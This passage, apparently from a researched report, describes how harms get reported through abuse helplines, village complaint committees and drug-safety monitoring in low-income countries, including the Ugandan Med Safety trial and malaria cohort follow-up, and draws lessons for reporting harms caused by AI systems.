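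The helpline found that platforms' own reporting systems were the biggest obstacle. A copyright claim often got an image removed when a complaint about gender-based abuse did not. As a result, the platform may record sexual abuse as a copyright dispute.

For images of children, Meri Trustline works with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material. A counsellor can send the child a secure, single-use link for submitting the image for assessment. Sometimes the counsellor files the report instead, because the child cannot manage the process or is too frightened to ask anyone else. IWF's *Meri Trustline* reports 184 submissions in 2025. Analysts judged 86 of them criminal under British law, compared with 10 the year before, and all 86 showed girls aged 16 or 17. The IWF interprets the increase as greater use of the tool. The count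 includes real photographs as well as any made with AI.

Pakistan's Digital Security Helpline, run by the Digital Rights Foundation, is larger. According to Dawn, it received 3,012 new complaints in 2025, down from 3,171 in 2024, and has handled 23,032 since 2016. ProPakistani's *Pakistan's Online Harassment Problem Is Getting Worse* (2026) reports that the helpline recorded 514 cases of image-based abuse and deepfakes among women and transgender women between May 2024 and December 2025, second only to hacking. The article also reports a jump in all complaints from 2,029 in 2024 to 3,012 in 2025, but its 2024 figure covers only the eight months from May. The monthly average was about 254 in those eight months and 251 in 2025.

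The helpline's records are more useful for showing where victims cannot get help. Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline Crosses 3,000 Complaints in 2025* (2026) reports that 892 complaints, about 30%, came from cities without an office of the national cybercrime agency. Yet staff refer 79% of harassment cases to that agency, according to The News' *DRF report warns of spike in minors cases, AI risks*. The foundation's own lawyers assisted in 143 cases, and staff supported 68 survivors in person. The foundation would have to learn what the agency did with the cases referred to it to calculate the share resolved.

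A responder at TechSakhi, an Indian helpline where women answer calls in Hindi, helped a caller remove an account that was spreading deepfakes of her, but felt she could do little for the caller's distress. BOOM's *Meet the Friendly Women Helping Women Fight Cyber Bullies* quotes the head of operations as saying that impersonation on such a scale may need a legal investigation to find the culprit.

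### Complaint committees in aid and development projects

Aid agencies and development projects often take complaints through a committee of local people. The World Bank requires governments that borrow for a project to give affected people a way to complain, and a village committee is a common one. Typically, residents choose the members at a public meeting, and a secretary writes complaints in a book. The committee settles what it can and passes the rest to project staff. Complaints about sexual abuse need a separate, confidential route because committee members may know the accused.

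Committees are better at correcting data than at correcting formulas. A cash-transfer programme might select families with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's income from visible traits such as roof material. If a surveyor records an iron roof on a thatched house, committee members can look at the roof and ask for a correction. But if a poor family has an iron roof because a charity donated it after a flood, the formula excludes them even though the entry is accurate, and the committee has no authority to change the formula.

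The committee can notice, however, that nine of the excluded families in its book have donated roofs. The programme's database probably has no field for who paid for a roof. If the secretary marks each case "data correct, complaint rejected", the people who maintain the formula won't learn of the pattern. The committee can help detect harms if it can report repeated complaints to them.

There is less evidence on how well these committees work than there is for the phone lines, and what a committee records depends heavily on who keeps its complaint book. A project could test a committee cheaply by sending someone from outside the village to ask thirty households whether they had a complaint and whether the committee wrote it down.

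### What makes a channel suit its callers

People who don't speak Hindi must find someone who does before they can use the CM Helpline. CGNet Swara can record messages in any language, but a moderator still has to understand them.

The listener's gender also matters, but there is little evidence on how much. Women contributed about 12% of CGNet Swara's posts. This was not unusual, since women made up 9.4% of district-level reporters and editors in the state of Chhattisgarh. The researchers recommended training camps for women and recorded prompts in a woman's voice, but tested neither. TechSakhi and the women-led Digital Rights Foundation assume that many women would rather talk to a woman about sexual abuse.

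Some people would rather not talk to a person. One CGNet Swara contributor said callers found it easier to raise sensitive matters with a machine, while others worried about how they would sound. TARSHI's *Safe Screens, Safe Relationships*, which describes Meri Trustline's cases, argues that help begins with being fully heard and that reporting comes later. A three-minute limit makes that difficult, and so do office hours. Meri Trustline takes calls from nine to five on weekdays, when schoolgirls are in class, whereas CGNet Swara routinely receives messages at night.

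Complaining as a group offers some protection, because an official cannot easily punish a whole village. It also shows how many people a problem affects. In 95 CGNet Swara success reports that gave the number of people helped, the median was 25 and the largest was 850. Group complaints suit harms that neighbours can see and discuss, such as a benefits formula that cuts off half a street, but not deepfakes, which the victim may not want anyone in the village to know about.

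One police officer told the researchers that people are often too afraid to approach the police, and that having CGNet Swara as a go-between made officers more effective. A respected elder can also help by persuading people that a phone line is safe. But if the elder helped choose who gets benefits, the people left out will need a way to complain without going through the elder.

### Do intermediaries decide who gets heard?

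Anyone who passes on complaints can also hold them back. CGNet Swara's moderators left many messages unpublished because they could not reach the contributor by phone to ask for missing details. This happened most often to callers in mountainous and rural areas with poor reception. Most of the contributors the researchers interviewed about unpublished messages did not know why theirs had not been published. One who recorded messages for a community said, "my credibility with the people goes down."

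Volunteers also affect where problems become known. The two areas where the researchers shadowed field champions produced 35% of all success reports. Some of this may reflect need, because one of the areas, Rewa, also ranked second among districts in complaints to the CM Helpline. A reader could not tell from the success reports alone whether an area had greater need or more energetic volunteers.

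A subtler risk is capture, in which volunteers' ties to officials or their pay can influence how they handle complaints. A field champion explained that volunteers must take care not to be too intrusive with officials, because they will need the same officials again. This is sensible, but it gives volunteers a reason to soften complaints. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (2019) reports that Mobile Vaani pays incentives to volunteers who promote it. A volunteer whose pay depends on numbers might favour easy cases.

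It makes more sense to check what intermediaries reject than to remove them, which would silence the people who depend on them most, including children whose counsellors file for them. A service can number every recording before anyone judges it, write down the reason for each rejection, and have an outsider listen to a sample of the rejected messages. If a service rejects 2,000 messages a year and the outsider finds genuine harms in 8 of a random 100, the service is rejecting roughly 160 genuine reports a year. The outsider should not work for the agency under complaint, because opinions about what is genuine vary widely. A CM Helpline operator thought 95% of complaints were genuine, while the officials who had to answer them said about 25%.

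The objection to local committees is harder to answer, because neighbours may exclude the weakest on purpose. In Gadhvayi, the state had trained a health worker to speak up for the village's health, but she left because the cholera had broken out among Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order. Reserved seats on a committee help only if the people who fill them can speak without fear. A second channel outside the village is a better safeguard. In Gadhvayi, a phone line of this kind brought the doctors.

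### What speech recognition and language models add

AI can now do part of the intake work. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021) already described tools to automate the moderation of voice forums. Current models can transcribe a message, draft a translation and ask follow-up questions at any hour. They can also group complaints that describe the same event in different words. Grouping complaints could help Akinyi most, because a program that reads 2,000 complaints about lenders might find the thirty that mention a borrowed phone, if somebody kept that detail.

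Models can also help with referral. Tattle's work for Meri Trustline uses a model to read platforms' policies, which could save a counsellor from searching for the rule an image breaks. The GSMA suggests using Mobile Vaani's recordings to train a model that matches callers' questions to answers in their own language. People who called about unpaid wages did not necessarily agree to that use, so a service should ask them first.

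These channels are weakest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing AI systems. The people the channels are meant for often speak these languages. A speech recogniser is likely to do worst on the names of villages and local lenders, which rarely appear in its training data, and these names are two of the four facts in a harm record. A transcript of a 100-word message with five wrong words is still 95% accurate, but the record is useless if those five include the lender and the village.

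Readers can tell when a transcript is garbled, but a language model can turn it into a fluent summary that names a plausible but wrong lender, and nobody in Nairobi would suspect a mistake. Services should therefore test whether their tools capture the four facts correctly in recordings from real callers, instead of relying on overall word accuracy. They should also keep the original recording and read the summary back to the caller before filing it, so that Akinyi could point out that the clerk or the machine had left out the phones.

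## Voluntary reporting of drug side effects in low-income countries

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they are in use, is the largest and oldest attempt to have professionals report harm on other people's behalf. It took shape after 1961, when doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects. The World Health Organization (WHO) started an international monitoring programme in 1968, and more than 160 countries now belong to it. Most of them rely heavily on nurses and doctors to voluntarily tell the authorities when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient, much as the paralegal passes on Akinyi's story.

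### From a clinic to the global database

Suppose a woman at an HIV clinic in Uganda tells a nurse that her feet have been numb since she changed drugs. The nurse can report this on a paper form, a web form or a phone app, or by WhatsApp, email or a free phone line. *Effectiveness of the Med Safety mobile application* (Kiguba, Mwebaza and colleagues, 2022) describes how such reports reach VigiBase, the WHO's global database. Local staff and officers of the drug regulator collect the paper forms and forward them to the National Pharmacovigilance Centre, where somebody types them into a database. Electronic reports go straight into a program called VigiFlow. The centre assesses the reports and sends them to VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden manages.

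In Ghana, managers at almost every health facility name a contact person who passes reports of side effects to the regulator, according to *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*. Reporting is voluntary for patients and health workers and compulsory for the companies that market the drugs. The regulator periodically searches its database for signals, meaning patterns that suggest a harm and justify an investigation.

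The nurse needs only a suspicion, not proof. But the report has to contain enough for somebody else to judge the suspicion. Zakumumpa, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, count a report as complete if it has six items:

- the patient's initials;
- the patient's age when the reaction began;
- the reaction;
- the date it began;
- the suspected medicine, with details;
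- who is reporting.

The date the numbness began matters because a drug cannot have caused numbness that started before the first tablet. To judge how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction, reviewers also want to know when the patient started the drug, what else the patient was taking and how the patient fared afterwards. In interviews, clinicians told Zakumumpa and colleagues that they had more than 18 fields to fill in.

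### How few reports come from poorer countries

VigiBase held about 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025 (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). Among reports not about COVID-19 vaccines, 1.6% came from the WHO's African Region, 2.9% from the Eastern Mediterranean and 4.1% from South-East Asia, which includes India, compared with 43.7% from the Americas.

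Regions are a poor substitute for income groups, since the Americas include both Haiti and the United States. The published figures by income disagree. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) puts the share from all low- and middle-income countries at 1.4% (463,052 reports) in August 2022, which looks far too low. *Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025), a master's thesis co-supervised by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, groups countries by an inequality-adjusted index of health, education and income. Between 2010 and 2022, again excluding COVID-19 vaccines, the least developed group sent about 842,000 reports and the next group sent 3.4 million, together about 18% of the total. Dhakal's groups do not match the World Bank's income categories, but that can hardly explain a ninefold difference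 in the number of reports.

According to Menang and colleagues, VigiBase held 103,499 reports from the African Region in September 2015 and 415,688 in October 2023. The region's share of the database rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%, because reporting also increased elsewhere.

Published reporting rates per person are old. Dhakal quotes an analysis of reports from 2000 to 2009, in which high-income countries sent 3 to 613 reports per million people a year and low-income countries sent 0 to 21. Menang and colleagues' counts allow a rough update. Between August 2022 and October 2023, the African Region added about 112,000 reports. With a population of around 1.2 billion, that is about 80 reports per million people a year, compared with about 450 worldwide. Both figures include reports about COVID-19 vaccines, and a country that sends a backlog can distort them.

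Some of this gap reflects fewer actual side effects, because people in poorer countries take fewer medicines. But patients who get treatment there seem to come to harm about as often as those in richer countries. Dhakal cites a review in which adverse drug reactions accounted for a median of 5.5% of hospital admissions in developing countries and 6.3% in developed ones.

Uganda has figures for how many people take its HIV drugs, so researchers can estimate how many reactions go unreported. Between October 2018 and September 2019, the national centre received 109 reports about dolutegravir, a new HIV drug that about 348,000 Ugandans were taking by then. That is 2.6 reports a month for every 100,000 patients. The rate for isoniazid, which prevents tuberculosis, was 1.0. Kiguba and colleagues calculated that these rates were barely 5% of the known incidence of the reactions in people with HIV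 elsewhere, so about 19 in 20 reactions went unreported. The estimate assumes that Ugandans react to the drugs as often as patients in other countries, and it covers only two drugs, both early in their roll-out.

### What stops health workers from reporting

*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2016 and counted how many found each barrier to reporting.

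| Barrier | High-income countries (18 studies) | Low- and middle-income countries (26 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little knowledge or training | 18 (100%) | 26 (100%) |
| Fear of blame, legal trouble or a damaged reputation | 13 (72%) | 17 (65%) |
| Lack of time | 10 (56%) | 11 (42%) |
| No feedback after reporting | 8 (44%) | 10 (38%) |
| Unclear how or where to report | 7 (39%) | 8 (31%) |
| No access to forms, internet or other tools | 5 (28%) | 16 (62%) |
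| Reporting is too complicated | 3 (17%) | 7 (27%) |

With so few studies, only the difference in access to tools is large enough to take seriously. Ishaqui and colleagues conclude that poorer countries should first make sure that workers have forms and can submit them. Fear is about as common in richer countries as in poorer ones, so better software has not solved that problem.

The table counts studies rather than workers, so a survey in which 5% of nurses report a barrier counts as much as one in which 90% do. The share of workers who reported fear ranged from 2% to 97% across studies. The label "high-income" is also misleading, because 11 of the 18 studies come from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, and none come from North America.

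Every study found a lack of knowledge, but training may not be the best remedy. Most of the studies were surveys, and Ishaqui and colleagues warn that workers' own answers can exaggerate gaps in knowledge and miss what goes on in their organisations. A pharmacist may find it easier to tick "I need more training" than "my manager would blame me". Few of the studies checked whether workers who named a barrier reported fewer side effects.

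### Why reports arrive incomplete

In 2024, Zakumumpa and colleagues looked more closely at one drug in Uganda, interviewing 36 HIV clinicians and holding eight focus groups with 56 patients at twelve health facilities. They found that the missing details had quite different causes.

The date a reaction began is the item most often missing from Ugandan reports, followed by the date the patient started the drug. Dates are missing because stable patients now collect six months of tablets at a time. A patient who felt ill in February may mention it in July and no longer remember when it started.

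Brand names and batch numbers are missing from reports because hardly anyone at the clinic knows them. Foreign donors buy most of the HIV drugs, many of them generics from India, and often only a hospital pharmacist sees the packaging details.

Patients don't mention the other things they take, particularly herbs. HIV drugs are free in Uganda, but patients often have to buy medicines for diabetes and high blood pressure, so many use herbal remedies instead. The HIV drug dolutegravir can also raise blood sugar, which makes it hard for a clinician to tell what caused a patient's symptoms.

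Patients also play down their symptoms to stay on dolutegravir, which they consider better than the alternative. Like Akinyi, one woman had weighed the consequences of speaking. She said the clinic would put her on a weaker drug if she mentioned her numb feet and loss of interest in sex.

Clinicians sometimes leave out the dose because it might show that they made a mistake, and the paper form asks for their name, phone number and clinic. A senior pharmacist confirmed that some reports had exposed errors, such as prescribing isoniazid without the vitamin that protects the nerves. A reporting system that is also used to check on staff will lose the most revealing reports.

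Many clinicians who recognise a reaction switch the patient to another drug without reporting it, a habit that Zakumumpa and colleagues call "professional agency". Several saw no point in reporting high blood sugar once everyone knew that dolutegravir could cause it. Handling reactions this way may be good care, but the national centre can't tell how common the problem has become. Feedback was also slow or absent. One clinician had reported several cases of lost libido without seeing any result, and said, "After a while we quit reporting." Another said that replies could take two months, by which time the clinic had already dealt with the patient.

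Workload makes these problems worse. One clinician described a line of 100 patients and said they had no energy left for long stories by the fortieth. Most clinicians preferred WhatsApp to the official forms because nearly all of them had it, it confirmed that messages had arrived, and it let them send photographs.

Interviews like these show reasons but not how common each one is. Clinic heads nominated the clinicians, and the patients had all reported a reaction in the previous year, so the interviews left out patients who never reported one.

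Dhakal found that 56% of reports from the least developed group of countries scored high on VigiBase's measure of completeness, compared with 18% from the most developed group. Doctors and pharmacists wrote two-thirds of the reports in the least developed group, while patients and other consumers wrote nearly half in the most developed. The United States also sends many reports without the written account of the case, which lowers their score. But a report that looks complete on this measure can still leave out herbs that the clinician didn't know the patient was taking.

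### Centres that collect reports but seldom analyse them

Even a complete report is of little use unless someone analyses it alongside others. Menang and colleagues interviewed nine specialists from eight countries and surveyed 50 more from 34 countries, most of them at regulators and national centres. All survey respondents said their country had working procedures for collecting reports, but only 54% said it had them for detecting signals, and 28% for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. Half did not know what proportion of the reports in their national database had been analysed.

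Some of these people may not have known what colleagues were doing, since the survey also included academics, donors and vaccination staff. But of the 26 respondents who called their country's capacity for analysis adequate, only 9 could confirm that somebody analysed the reports that did not go to the national safety committee, and say who. These committees of outside experts mostly judge individual serious cases. They typically meet every three months, and many centres struggle to pay for the meetings.

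For decades, donors and governments concentrated on getting more reports. Menang and colleagues quote a regulator who said people then began to ask "where are the fruits". Most safety decisions in these countries still follow decisions in richer ones. But Eritrea used its own reports to identify movement disorders in children and young adults taking a malaria drug, and Uganda used its own to identify high blood sugar in people taking dolutegravir. One regulator said its country had recalled about 75 products based on such data.

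Pharmacovigilance systems face other persistent difficulties besides a shortage of analysts, including dependence on donors, high staff turnover and weakly enforced rules (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025, *Building functional and sustainable pharmacovigilance systems*). By December 2024, only 15 low- and middle-income countries had reached the third of the WHO's four levels of regulatory maturity, which indicates a well-functioning system. These weaknesses also help to explain why clinicians hear so little back, since a centre cannot give feedback on reports it has not analysed.

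### The Med Safety trial

Uganda has tested whether a better tool would bring in more reports. The tool, Med Safety, is a free phone app that began in a European research project and that Britain's medicines regulator adapted for poorer countries. Health workers can fill in a report offline and send it once they have a connection, and the national centre can send them safety alerts in return. Similar apps in Britain, the Netherlands and Croatia had produced only one to seven reports a month per 1,000 downloads.

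Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, ran a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole sites instead of individuals. Colleagues at one clinic share phones and advice, so giving the app to only half of them would have made the comparison less reliable. The researchers planned for 191 HIV-treatment sites in each arm. They needed only 114 per arm to detect a 25% increase, but added more in case health workers lacked smartphones, dropped out or shared the app with the other arm. The trial gave the app to 184 sites and not to another 183, with 2,464 health workers across all of them. These sites made up a fifth of Uganda's HIV clinics and treated about 80% of patients on dolutegravir.

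In both arms, pharmacists visited each site and spent about two hours teaching staff to recognise reactions and report them on paper and online. They left posters and brochures and sent monthly reminders for six months. In the app arm, they also introduced Med Safety and helped interested staff install it on their own phones. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding the app to training.

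The main outcome was the number of reports a site's health workers sent per 100,000 person-months, where one person-month is one patient taking dolutegravir for one month. Enrolment began in August 2020, and the study followed the typical site for just over three years. The table gives average rates estimated with a statistical model. The last column shows how many times higher the rate was with the app, and gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval).

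| Type of report | Without the app | With the app | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reactions (main outcome) | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.73 (1.26 to 2.37) |
| Reactions to dolutegravir | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.92 (1.42 to 2.60) |
| Non-serious reactions | 3.2 | 6.5 | 1.97 (1.51 to 2.59) |
| Serious reactions | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.22 (0.83 to 1.78) |
| Serious reactions to dolutegravir | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.30 (0.62 to 2.72) |

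The app clearly increased reporting, by about 73%, but the absolute gain was small. At these rates, a clinic with 900 patients would send between three and four reports in three years instead of two. Of the 184 sites with the app, 95 sent no reports. Other sites sent so many that dividing all 3,622 reports by all the patient time gives about 23 per 100,000 person-months, more than double the average in either arm.

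The trial found no clear effect on reports of serious reactions, but the interval is compatible with an increase of more than three-quarters. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers report serious reactions whatever the method. The trial did not measure how many serious reactions occurred, so it cannot show whether most of them reached the centre.

The effect lasted at least two years. In the second year the app sites reported about 3.4 times as much as the control sites, compared with 2.7 times in the first, although the researchers decided on this analysis only afterwards. Only 8% of control sites sent a report through the app. The trial's safety board stopped the study in December 2023 because it had collected far more reports and patient time than planned.

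Having more reports did not necessarily improve the evidence. Most of the serious reports that two of the researchers reviewed met the WHO's minimum of a patient, a medicine, an event and a reporter, but they often lacked the date the reaction began, its outcome, or when the patient started the drug. It is still unknown whether the app made reports better or worse. Kiguba and colleagues dropped their plan to analyse whether the drugs had probably caused the reactions, because the national database recorded this too inconsistently.

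The researchers conclude that apps are worth adding to drug monitoring in Uganda and similar countries, but that high reporting rates will also need regular training and support. They call the increase in reporting modest and think this is because an app makes reporting convenient but doesn't prompt anyone to do it. Other trials support their conclusion. An education programme in Spain doubled reporting, and some combinations of methods have raised it up to 14 times. A small trial in Laos found a tenfold increase with an app, but it compared just two hospitals over four months, so the Ugandan result is much more reliable. Staff from the Ugandan regulator, which runs the app, and from the British regulator took part in the research, but the people who assessed the incoming reports did not know which trial arm each report came from.

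### What carries over to AI

A health worker who sees an AI system give bad advice has the same reasons to keep quiet as one who sees a drug reaction. Suppose an antenatal clinic uses a program that advises which women to refer to hospital. A nurse who followed wrong advice may fear that a report would call her own judgement into question. A nurse who has learned to ignore the program's advice on twin pregnancies will protect her own patients, but the clinic in the next district won't find out about the problem. So an AI reporting system would also need to keep reports away from the people who discipline staff, and to tell reporters quickly what happened to their reports. The trial suggests that a simple reporting tool on nurses' own phones would help too, if they are trained first.

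The form would have to ask for the antenatal program's version number. This serves the same purpose as a medicine's batch number, and a nurse is no more likely to know it. A medicine has a name, a dose and a prescriber, and a tablet from one batch is the same in March as in May, but the program can change overnight without the nurse noticing. Say the old version missed 1 in 100 women who needed a referral and a mid-month update raises this to 5 in 100. Reports that give only the program's name will mix the two versions, and an analyst will see an average of about 3 in 100 for the month.

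One advantage of software over a pill is that it can record details of its own use. A button marked "report a problem with this advice" could attach the version, the time, the information the nurse entered and the answer she received, so she would only need to add what happened to the patient. This would fill in the kind of fields that Ugandan clinicians leave blank, but only if the operator keeps the logs and lets an independent centre see them.

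A button for reporting harms won't help workers who never see the AI system. A pharmacist knows which drugs are on the shelf, but a social worker who receives a list of families to visit may not know that a model ranked them, and would blame a bad list on the office that sent it. Before asking such workers for reports, an agency would have to tell them which AI systems affect their cases, what each one decides and when it last changed. To allow estimates of how many reports are missing, the agency would also have to publish how many people each system has scored, since the Ugandan estimate depended on knowing how many patients took the drug.

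Health workers also see HIV patients again when they come back for more tablets. A lender that refuses Akinyi a loan has no follow-up appointment with her and no staff whose job is to ask how she has been since.

Poorer countries can borrow many decisions about medicines because people elsewhere take the same drugs. This works less well for AI. If a ministry builds a scoring model on its own household survey, no other country uses that model, so no foreign regulator will find its faults first. A national centre that collected reports about the model without analysing them could not rely on another country's conclusions.

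## Following up people who have been exposed

In active follow-up, someone outside Akinyi's lender asks how she has been since it refused her a loan, which nobody at the lender will do. Drug-safety specialists call their version cohort event monitoring, and the WHO recommends it alongside voluntary reporting.

### From a list to a comparison

Applied to the lender, active follow-up would have five steps:

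1. List the exposed. The lender hands over every application its new model scored in March, including the refusals.
2. Draw a sample. Investigators pick 3,000 applicants at random, so that nobody at the lender chooses whom they ask.
3. Contact them at set times. An interviewer rings after a week and again after three months, because a failing business takes time to fail.
4. Ask about every adverse event, whether or not the loan decision seems to have caused it. Did the applicant borrow from someone else, run out of stock, or take a child out of school?
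5. Compare. Interviewers put the same questions to people who applied in January, before the new model, or to applicants whom the old model still scores.

Akinyi only has to answer the phone and describe her last few weeks. She doesn't have to complain, find the right office or know that a program scored her. Suppose 60 of 1,000 January applicants had to close their stalls, and 110 of 1,000 March applicants did. Even if all 110 blame bad luck, the investigators can look into the increase.

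The comparison matters because people often have problems before they start using the product. *Anti-malarial drug safety information obtained through routine monitoring in a rural district* (Brasseur, Vaillant and Olliaro, 2012) describes how nurses at five rural health facilities in south-western Senegal followed 3,708 malaria patients who took the drug combination artesunate-amodiaquine between 2001 and 2009. The nurses asked about ten listed symptoms, and any others, before the first dose, during the three days of treatment and up to day 28. Community health workers looked for patients who missed an appointment.

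Patients reported 1,144 adverse events after starting treatment. But malaria itself causes headaches and vomiting, and only 688 of the events were new or worse than before the first tablet. Without the interview before treatment, the nurses would have overstated the drug's possible harm by about 70%. A follow-up of people who ask a chatbot about chest pain would have the same problem, since many of them are already ill when they ask.

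The nurses also recorded 19 serious events, about 5 per 1,000 patients. These included two deaths, one of them from a road accident. Road accidents are relevant when monitoring a malaria drug because a drug that makes people dizzy could cause them, and nobody would notice the link if each nurse left them out as irrelevant.

The cohort also revealed a fault that patients could hardly have complained about, because a patient with a headache had no way of knowing that the packaging was the cause. One form of the drug, which packed the two medicines side by side, gave more than 40% of patients too high a dose, and overdosed patients had at least twice the odds of new or worse symptoms. The difference was statistically clear only in the years when that packaging dominated.

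### Does asking find more than waiting?

The best comparison comes from southern Senegal, where community health workers go door to door in the malaria season, giving preventive drugs to children under ten. *Evaluation of Two Strategies for Community-Based Safety Monitoring during Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (Ndiaye, Diallo and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of two ways of finding side effects over three monthly rounds in 2015.

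At three health posts in Kolda district, workers gave parents a card with pictures of fever, vomiting, rash and pain, and came back 6 to 12 days after the round began to ask what had happened. At two posts in Sedhiou district, the project encouraged parents to tell a nurse or a trained health worker in their village if a child fell ill, and the worker sent a report through a phone app. Nobody went back to ask these parents. Three other posts in each district used the ordinary national system, in which nurses report voluntarily.

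| District and method | Adverse events | Monthly treatments | Events per 1,000 treatments | Vomiting per 1,000 treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolda, national system | 103 | 31,818 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Kolda, active follow-up | 680 | 31,452 | 21.6 | 10.7 |
| Sedhiou, national system | 55 | 33,333 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Sedhiou, village reporting by phone | 1,145 | 37,458 | 30.6 | 10.4 |

Active follow-up through home visits found almost seven times as many events as the national system in the same district. That comparison included only six posts, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 34. Village reporting found 18 times as many events as the national system, but it ran all month, while the home visits covered only about the first ten days. In those ten days, village reporting found 927 events, or about 25 per 1,000 treatments, close to the rate for home visits. The two methods also found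 almost the same rate of vomiting, a known effect of one of the drugs.

This surprised the researchers, who had expected parents not to report mild side effects unless asked. Passive reporting seems able to match active follow-up when reporting is easy enough. Sedhiou had trained people in the villages, a campaign urging parents to speak up, and a project team that texted every worker daily and checked with those who had sent nothing that there was nothing to send. That is much more than the Ugandan trial's app, which raised reporting by 73% on its own. The health workers preferred village reporting because home visits took so much of their time.

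But every parent in Sedhiou had watched the child swallow the tablets. Village reporting could work for an AI system that people can see, such as a chatbot that a farm adviser consults in front of them. It wouldn't work for a hidden credit score, so the extra expense of going back and asking people is easiest to justify for hidden systems.

Neither method showed how many events the drugs had caused. The study had no untreated children for comparison, and children often have fevers in the rainy season anyway. Experts could not judge the cause in 36% of the village reports.

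Asking exposed people directly can also miss harms. *Experience of safety monitoring in the context of a prospective observational study* (Kabanywanyi, Mulure and colleagues, 2010) covers 31 months in which 181,609 patients in two rural Tanzanian districts received a new malaria drug. Health facilities sent in 59 reports of side effects, and the field staff of a population survey sent 7. A separate survey asked 552 malaria patients directly about adverse events and added only one report. If 12% of them had had an adverse event, as in the Senegalese cohort, there would have been about 66. The Tanzanian drug was different and may have been gentler, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. The survey was mainly about whether patients were satisfied and had taken all their tablets, and a question about harm may get little attention in such an interview.

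### Keeping it going for years

Follow-up adds work for people who are already busy. Nurses at the Senegalese facilities enrolled as many patients as they felt able to. They enrolled 99% of eligible patients in 2001, but the share fell until 2007. Over the nine years, they enrolled 26% of everyone who received the drug. One facility enrolled 65% of its patients with confirmed malaria, and another enrolled 14%.

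The quality of the records fell too. In 2003, the year with the most patients, fewer than 2% had any symptom on record from before treatment, although all of them had confirmed malaria. In 2001 and again from 2007, the figure was above 90%. The nurses had evidently stopped filling in that part of the form, so the comparison with an earlier period was of little use in 2003. Brasseur and colleagues had no money for quality control, and they say that anyone planning such a system should first make a realistic estimate of what it would cost to maintain.

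In Tanzania, reports peaked soon after a training day in October 2007 and then declined until the next one, 18 months later. More than half of the staff at the second session had not attended the first, mostly because they had since moved into the area.

A project in Côte d'Ivoire assigned follow-up to 70 community health workers with bicycles, who visited malaria patients at home 3 to 10 days after treatment. Assi, Aba and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Safety of a fixed-dose combination of artesunate and amodiaquine*. The workers covered 15,228 episodes of malaria, found adverse events in 13% of them, and lost touch with only 36 patients, despite a civil war in the middle of the study. Sanofi, which makes the drug, was one of the partners. The health centres had already left out of the study people they did not expect to be able to follow up, which was one of the three most common reasons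 for exclusion. This makes the low loss less impressive, because a study can report almost perfect follow-up while providing no information about the people who are hardest to reach.

### Household surveys and sentinel sites

If there is no list of exposed people, or the operator refuses to share it, investigators can survey whole households and ask who has been exposed. This works best in a sentinel site, a place that an agency chooses to monitor much more closely than it could monitor everywhere. Ndiaye and colleagues suggest using their methods in such sites whenever a new health programme starts.

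In three rural Tanzanian districts, field staff already visited households in monitored villages three times a year to record births, deaths and moves. Njau, Kabanywanyi and colleagues used these sites, which had about 157,000 residents, to look for severe reactions to malaria drugs in 2004 and 2005 (*Adverse drug events resulting from use of drugs with sulphonamide-containing anti-malarials*, 2013). They trained clinicians at 33 health facilities to recognise and report these reactions. In two household surveys, they also asked 16,290 people which malaria drugs they had taken in the past 90 days and whether they had had any ill effects. Medical officers checked with local clinics to avoid counting anyone twice, then visited every suspected case at home.

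The clinics found 44 suspected cases and the surveys found 51. The officers could not trace 16 of these 95 people because they had moved away, lived beyond passable roads or had a wrong address on record. Among those they did trace, physicians judged 34 cases to be probable drug reactions and 33 to be possible ones. The clinics had found at least two-thirds of the probable cases, although the surveys had found more suspected ones. The surveys still added people whom the clinics would have missed, since up to 40% of patients in the area went to drug shops and other private sellers.

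The researchers also used the surveys to estimate how many courses of a drug the whole population took in a year, based on the share of people who had taken it in the past two weeks. With that total as the denominator, they estimated that the older drug, sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine, caused 25 probable reactions per 100,000 courses in two of the districts and 11.6 in the third.

Home visits also showed how much the reactions cost patients' families. Among 50 cases with full information, the median cost was $10 and the highest was $226. Some families sold part of their harvest or borrowed money to pay. The average cost was about ten times what other studies had found households spent on a bout of malaria.

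A survey on AI harms would have to ask people which services they had dealt with, for example whether they had applied to a particular lender for a loan in March. Investigators would still need the lender or a regulator to tell them which decisions a model made.

A bigger problem is that when few people are exposed, most interviews in a general survey go to people who weren't. Malaria drugs were common in these districts, where residents took about one course every two years. But if only 2% of people had applied to Akinyi's lender, a survey of 16,290 would reach about 326 applicants. Household surveys therefore suit systems that affect a large part of the population, such as a formula for food aid.

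### How many people to follow

Suppose a harm affects each person independently with probability r. The chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − r)ⁿ. If that chance is 5%, r is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if investigators follow 3,000 people and none is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one case.

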